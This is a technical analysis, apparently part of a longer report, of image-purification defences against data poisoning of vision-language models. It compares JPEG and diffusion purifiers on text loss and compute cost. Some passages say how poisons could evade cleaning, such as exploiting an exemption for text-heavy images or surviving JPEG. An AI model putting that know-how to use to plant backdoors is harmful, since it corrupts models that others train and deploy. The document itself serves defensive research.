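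Even mild JPEG compression can affect answers that depend on small marks. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) compares quality settings of 70, 80 and 90, at which people barely notice the changes. In one test, models answer questions about the depth of points marked on a photo with small labelled circles. Their ranking shifted considerably with the quality setting, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places. This is not evidence of a large loss, because small changes in accuracy can reorder models that score close together. It does show that human perception is a poor guide to whether a VLM will give the same answer after compression.

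### Scores that miss the damage

Captions rarely mention small print, so caption scores can stay high even when that text is lost. On the COCO photo set, DiffCAP raised LLaVA's caption score on clean images from 115.5 to 120.4, while LLaVA's TextVQA score fell by almost 9 points. DiffCAP also slightly improved a larger LLaVA model's results on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are present. Fu and colleagues' text results contradict their claim that DiffCAP causes no noticeable loss of fidelity.

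In *CODEFEND*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) also judged side effects by captions. They fine-tuned a diffusion-based image editor on pairs of attacked and clean pictures to remove perturbations without redrawing the rest of the image. They compared LLaVA-1.5's captions for clean images using CLIP score, a measure of similarity in meaning. The score fell from 95.13 to 79.48 with DiffPure, but only to 90.96 with their editor and to 91.12 when they also added a protective phrase to the prompt.

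This is good evidence that training a purifier for the task preserves more of the general scene. It is only weak evidence that the text on a receipt survives, because a caption such as "a receipt on a table" is correct whatever total the purified image shows. Fine-tuning the purifier also requires examples of the attack, which a trainer guarding against an unknown poison does not have.

*VisionThink* (2025) also reports this problem in VLMs, for methods that reduce computation by giving the language model fewer image tokens. These methods remain competitive on general questions but lose a lot of accuracy on reading text. A trainer who checks only a general benchmark after cleaning the data could easily miss a similar loss.

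Pixel measures have a different weakness in that they can miss damage to small text. If a purifier changes four pixels by 200 levels and leaves the rest of a 336 by 336 receipt unchanged, the peak signal-to-noise ratio is about 47 decibels, which normally indicates an excellent copy, but the total on the receipt may be wrong. By this measure, purifiers alter photos more than some poisons do. On COCO images with LLaVA, Fu and colleagues report 25.41 decibels for DiffPure and 29.76 for DiffCAP, or typical errors of about 14 and 8 grey levels. The poisons of Jian and Yang differ from the original photos by about 5 grey levels.

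A more direct method is to check whether text is still readable after reconstruction. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *TokBench* for the autoencoders and other networks that image generators use to encode and rebuild pictures. Latent diffusion purifiers rely on the same kind of network. The test contains 76,126 pieces of text in 6,000 images, including receipts and other documents. They excluded text less than 5 pixels high or wide and kept only text that a recognition program could read in the original, so any text that can't be read after reconstruction was probably damaged by it.

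They count a word as correct only if every character matches, including capitals. A second, more lenient score for a single word is

1 − D / max(l, l̂),

where D is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the recognised word into the true one, and l and l̂ are the lengths of the two words. If 18.60 becomes 13.60, this score is 0.8, but the exact-match score is zero. Exact match is the better guide for amounts, dates and names, where one wrong character makes the answer false.

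Wu and colleagues also compared faces before and after reconstruction using a face-recognition network. They found that current encoders have difficulty preserving fine text and faces, especially small ones, and that standard image-quality measures did not reliably detect the damage.

### What changes when the model trains on cleaned images

These text scores come from testing already trained models on altered images. A model fine-tuned on altered images is in the reverse situation, since users will show it ordinary ones.

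Zhang and colleagues divide the loss at test time into information that compression destroys and the model's failure to handle unfamiliar images. They reduced only the second part, with a small trained add-on that improved performance on compressed images by 10 to 30 per cent. Fine-tuning on cleaned images might bring a similar benefit, so the test-time figures may overstate what a model fails to learn. But those figures exclude the harm from answers that contradict the image, which arises only in training and could make the real loss larger.

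Some studies have trained VLMs on cleaned images, but they do not establish whether losing small text makes a model worse at reading documents. Zhao and colleagues included documents in their tests of JPEG and DiffPure, but they compared protected and unprotected data after cleaning both, so their comparison does not measure the effect of text that cleaning removed from both. A trainer would also need to compare a model trained on cleaned, unprotected images with one trained on unprotected images left uncleaned, testing both on ordinary documents.

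Jian and Yang conclude from stable clean accuracy that JPEG does not substantially affect a model's normal behaviour. Their experiment cannot support such a broad claim, because they left the clean training images uncompressed. Their accuracy tests on Biden, blue cars and green traffic lights also did not require the model to read text, and JPEG preserves a car's colour well because it covers a large area.

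The clean training data were also a poor test of text loss, because they consisted of 5,172 pairs of image descriptions and 7,111 pairs of yes-or-no answers about objects. Jian and Yang measured general ability on two broader question sets, but report those scores for training without JPEG. The result is compatible with a mild effect on small text, a severe one or none.

### Ways to keep the text

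The simplest remedy is to leave text-heavy images uncleaned, but then poisoned images that contain a lot of text would also go uncleaned. In the Biden attack by Xu and colleagues, 50 poisoned images were enough, and an attacker could easily find 50 news photos with a headline across the bottom. Captions that correctly describe Biden would still pass review. An attacker who knew about the exemption could make every poisoned image qualify for it.

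Basing the exemption on where an image came from is safer. A company might exempt documents that it scanned itself but clean every receipt contributed by strangers. Another compromise is to use JPEG on text-heavy images and diffusion on the rest. This would preserve text better than using diffusion on everything, but most of the Shadowcast poisons survived JPEG, so text-heavy images would still be easier for an attacker to exploit.

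The trainer could also exempt only the areas that contain text. If text covers a tenth of the picture and the perturbation is spread evenly, the exempted part has about a third of the full perturbation's ℓ2 norm. That weakens the attack unless the attacker chooses a picture covered in text or concentrates the useful changes near the text.

Cleaning at a higher resolution makes small text harder to erase, but the original photo must be large enough, because enlarging a small image does not bring back lost strokes. If the trainer cleans the receipt at 672 by 672 pixels, the minus sign covers 16 pixels instead of four, and its strength relative to the noise doubles, from 3.2 to 6.4 for faded print at t=100. The higher resolution also makes the perturbation harder to erase. For a perturbation that changes every pixel by 8 levels, the length relative to the noise doubles from about 108 to 216.

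Tiling cleans a large photo without first shrinking it to the size a diffusion model accepts. The trainer cuts the photo into tiles, purifies each one and puts them back together. A photo of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels gives 16 tiles of 336 by 336. Letters stay at their original size, but a cut may run through a word, and the denoiser cannot use text in one tile to restore a damaged letter in another. Overlapping the tiles reduces this problem but creates more tiles to process. As with any increase in resolution, the attacker also gets more pixels to alter.

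Better reconstruction networks may eventually reduce this loss of detail. *InsightTok* (2026) presents an image encoder and decoder designed to reproduce text and faces more faithfully, and uses TokBench to measure face similarity. It is intended for image generation, so success there does not show that it would remove a poison. A network that preserves finer detail could also preserve more of the perturbation, so it would have to reproduce letters while removing faint patterns of the same size.

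Trainers can check for lost text by running a text-recognition program on each image before and after cleaning and looking for words or numbers that the paired answer quotes. If the program reads an amount such as 18.60 in the original but not in the cleaned image, they can try a gentler setting, remove the amount from the answer or drop the example. Pasting the original text back into the image would also restore any perturbation in those pixels. Removing the amount from the answer avoids this and fixes the mismatch, but the model then has fewer examples of small print to learn from.

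## Computing cost for a whole dataset

Re-encoding all the images in LLaVA-1.5's instruction-tuning data as JPEGs takes about an hour on one processor core. Purifying them with DiffPure can take more computing than the fine-tuning itself. For either method, the time is

hours = N · s / (3,600 · P),

where N is the number of images, s is the time per image in seconds and P is the number of processors working in parallel. Adding processors shortens the wait, but the total work stays at N·s/3,600 processor-hours. The trainer also needs space to store the results.

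### What sets the time per image

JPEG compression requires decoding each original file and encoding a new one, and the time for both steps grows roughly with the number of pixels. Fu and colleagues measured 0.01 seconds per image on an ordinary processor for JPEG-DL, the trainable JPEG layer they compared with diffusion. A standard JPEG library uses fixed tables and highly optimized code, so it probably takes less time on images of similar size. Even at 0.01 seconds per image, reading and writing the files may take longer than the compression.

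A diffusion purifier runs a large neural network once per denoising step, so its time per image is roughly

s = K · c,

where K is the number of steps and c is the time for one run of the network. *FlowPure* (2025) confirms that the number of runs accounts for most of the purification time. In *DRIFT* (2025), DiffPure took 5.52 seconds per ImageNet photo at t*=0.05, 11.06 seconds at t*=0.10 and 17.07 seconds at t*=0.15, or about 0.11 seconds per step. The purifier in *NADD* (2026) shows the same pattern, with 12.3 seconds for 100 steps and 24.7 for 200. A higher noise level therefore costs more computing as well as more detail. In the photo-album study by Miao and colleagues, 250 steps would have taken about two and a half times as long as 100, and recovered less.

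The time for one run depends on the network, the graphics card and the image size. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 12.39 seconds for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and 81.54 seconds on ImageNet, using batches of 32 images on an A40 card. ImageNet photos at 256 by 256 pixels have 64 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, but the time rose less than sevenfold. This ratio is not a reliable estimate of how much longer a single network would take on larger images, because purifiers normally use a different network for each dataset and tiny images can leave much of a card idle.

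Tiling gives a simpler estimate for large photos. If one tile takes 2.3 seconds, a photo cut into 16 tiles takes about 37 seconds.

Processing images in batches may save little time. Fu and colleagues measured 2.3 seconds per image for DiffPure when processing one image at a time on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports 165 seconds for a batch of 64 on the same type of card, or 2.6 seconds per image. The settings may differ, but the similar times suggest that a single image already uses most of the card's computing capacity.

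### Faster purifiers

The most direct way to save time is to run the network less often. DiffCAP, from Fu and colleagues, takes 1.1 seconds per image because it usually adds less noise than DiffPure and so needs fewer runs of the network to remove it. Adding the noise and checking the image's features take only about 10 milliseconds per iteration.

A faster sampler covers the same noise range in fewer steps. In *FMVP* (2026), a study of video classifiers, switching DiffPure from the standard DDPM sampler to DDIM cut the time from 35.91 to 3.62 seconds per video on an RTX 4090. A similar saving on still images would cut 2.3 seconds to about 0.23. The trainer would have to retest the defence, because larger steps can change the reconstruction.

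One-step purifiers reduce the time further. Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, train a version of Stable Diffusion to clean a noisy image in a single run. Their method, OSCP, takes about 0.1 seconds per ImageNet photo, compared with about 11 seconds for DiffPure on the same graphics card. It takes about 0.5 seconds for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel face photo. The noise level does not affect its running time. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, report about 0.2 seconds for a similar method.

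Both teams trained their purifiers on perturbations made to fool a ResNet-50 classifier and tested them on images attacked at test time, so the results do not show that one-step purification stops a poison in VLM training data. OSCP also distorts images about as much as DiffPure by one pixel measure, with both producing a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 24.1 decibels, a typical error of 16 grey levels. Faster purification may also reduce the computation that adaptive attacks need.

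The fastest learned purifiers have so far been used on much smaller images. *PureGen* (2024) reports that purifying CIFAR-10 on a TPU v3, one of Google's AI processors, took 4,181 seconds with its diffusion model and 923 seconds with its energy-based model. For 50,000 images, that is 84 and 18 milliseconds each. If the diffusion time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, a 256 by 256 image would take 5.4 seconds, which is within the range measured for DiffPure.

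Branch and colleagues say PureVQ-GAN is more than 50 times faster than purifiers that need hundreds of steps, because it needs only one pass. They don't give a time in seconds. If the comparison were with PureGen's diffusion model on the same hardware, PureVQ-GAN would take less than 2 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image.

The ratio also excludes the computation needed to train the purifier. Branch and colleagues trained theirs for 100 passes over the dataset, which for CIFAR-10 means processing 5 million images and updating the weights. Cleaning the dataset afterwards means processing only 50,000 images. If a purifier has to be built for larger photos, training it could therefore take far more computation than using it.

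### The sum for two datasets

LLaVA-1.5's instruction mix has about 665,000 examples, of which about 40,000 contain only text. Many of the others share images. The images come from COCO (about 118,000 photos), Visual Genome (about 108,000 photos), and sets of about 80,000 book covers and 22,000 photos with text in them, so the mix has at most about 330,000 distinct images. Purifying the image in every example separately would take nearly twice the necessary computation.

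FineVision, an open dataset that Hugging Face released in 2025, has about 17.3 million images. The table applies the measured times to both datasets, assuming the trainer cleans each image at about the size used in the measurement. The hours are for one processor or graphics card.

| Method and source of the time | Seconds per image | LLaVA-1.5 mix, hours | FineVision, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG-DL on a processor, Fu and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.9 | 48 |
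| OSCP, Lei and colleagues | 0.1 | 9 | 480 |
| DBLP, Huang and colleagues | 0.2 | 18 | 960 |
| DiffCAP on an A100, Fu and colleagues | 1.1 | 101 | 5,300 |
| DiffPure on an A100, Fu and colleagues | 2.3 | 211 | 11,100 |
| DiffPure at step 150, Lei and colleagues | 11 | 1,010 | 52,900 |
| DiffPure, Huang and colleagues | 53 | 4,860 | 255,000 |

The three times for DiffPure differ by a factor of 23. Noise level explains part of the difference, since Fu and colleagues used about 75 steps and Lei and colleagues used 150. The measuring conditions probably explain much of the rest. Huang and colleagues also list OSCP at about 0.8 seconds, eight times as long as Lei and colleagues measured, so the conditions in Huang and colleagues' tests seem to have slowed both methods. A trial on the trainer's own hardware would give the most reliable estimate. At the fastest DiffPure time in the table, 300 images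 would take less than 12 minutes.

Even at that fastest time, DiffPure would take about a week to process FineVision on 64 A100s, compared with about 45 minutes for JPEG compression on 64 CPU cores.

Storage is a smaller problem. An uncompressed colour image of 336 by 336 pixels takes about 339 kilobytes, so the cleaned LLaVA-1.5 images would fill 112 gigabytes and the FineVision images 5.9 terabytes. If each image were saved as a JPEG of 30 kilobytes, which is a plausible size, LLaVA-1.5 would take about 10 gigabytes and FineVision about 520. However, saving purified images as JPEGs adds a second round of loss. The trainer should also keep the originals, because neither method can be reversed and a better purifier may appear later.

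### Compared with fine-tuning and with the attack

Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 takes about 10 hours on eight A100s, or 80 card-hours, according to its developers. DiffPure would take 211 card-hours, more than two and a half times as much as the fine-tuning. DiffCAP would take slightly more than the fine-tuning, and OSCP would take about a tenth as much if its time carried over to an A100. JPEG compression takes negligible computing and does not need a graphics card.

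The larger the model being fine-tuned, the less computing time diffusion denoising takes relative to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 0.4 seconds of A100 time per example. Fine-tuning a model that needs ten times as much computing per example would take about 800 card-hours, but cleaning the images would still take 211.

Many fine-tuning datasets are also much smaller than LLaVA-1.5's. Xu and colleagues used about 3,500 clean pairs in their Shadowcast experiments. Processing these plus 50 poisons would take about 2.3 hours with DiffPure on one A100, and 36 seconds with JPEG. For a dataset of this size, computing time is a weak reason to reject diffusion, and the loss of small text is a stronger one.

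An attacker needs about 1.2 hours to make 50 Shadowcast poisons, at 86 seconds each on an A4000, a less powerful card than an A100. That is about half as many card-hours as a trainer needs to purify the whole dataset.

For a larger dataset, the comparison depends on how many poisons the attack needs. If 50 were still enough to poison LLaVA-1.5's full mix, the trainer would spend 211 hours countering 1.2 hours of the attacker's work. If the attack needed the same poison rate of 1.4 per cent, the attacker would spend 222 hours making about 9,300 poisons. Xu and colleagues tested only the smaller set, so their results do not show which case is closer to the truth.

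An attacker who prepares for diffusion needs much more computing, perhaps hundreds of card-days for 50 images by the earlier estimate. Purification can therefore add more computing to a successful attack than it adds to training, provided that ordinary poisons do not survive it.

### Reusing, limiting and repeating the work

Cleaning takes less compute per model when the trainer saves and reuses the cleaned images. In the *PureGen* experiments, training one classifier took 3,690 seconds, and purifying the data with the diffusion model more than doubled the total. Spread over 100 classifiers, the same purification adds 42 seconds to each. VLM developers often fine-tune several times to compare settings. Over 20 runs on the LLaVA-1.5 mix, the 211 hours for DiffPure would average about 11 hours per run.

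Branch and colleagues instead pass each batch through PureVQ-GAN during training, which repeats the purification on every pass over the data. This is practical with a fast purifier, and with JPEG it avoids storing a second copy of the dataset. With DiffPure, every pass would need as much computation as the first.

The trainer can also save time by cleaning only images from untrusted sources. If these make up a fifth of the LLaVA-1.5 mix, DiffPure takes 42 hours instead of 211. This approach depends on trusting the right sources, because any poisoned image from a trusted source goes into training uncleaned.

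Software can also choose which images to purify. A variant called PureGen-Filt scores every image with the energy-based model and purifies only the most suspicious ones. In most of the CIFAR-10 tests, attack success rates were close to those from purifying every image with diffusion, but finding the right cut-off took an extensive search. The approach looks less promising for VLMs because filters did poorly in Jian and Yang's tests.

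Some purifiers need preparation for each new kind of perturbation. BridgePure, Wang and colleagues' method, learns from pairs of images before and after a known protection tool has altered them, which a trainer facing an unknown poisoner does not have. Training takes about 24 hours, and cleaning then takes 138 seconds for a batch of 64 on an A100, only slightly less than DiffPure. Spread over the whole dataset, the training time adds about a quarter of a second per image for the LLaVA-1.5 mix and 5 milliseconds for FineVision.

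Changing the purifier or the noise level requires cleaning the original images again, and switching to a VLM with a different input size may too. Choosing a noise level by trial can therefore take more computing time than the final cleaning. At the speeds in *DRIFT*, purifying all 330,000 LLaVA-1.5 images at each of its three noise levels would take about 3,100 card-hours. Running the comparison on 5,000 images would take about 47 card-hours, plus the time to fine-tune and test a model on each version.
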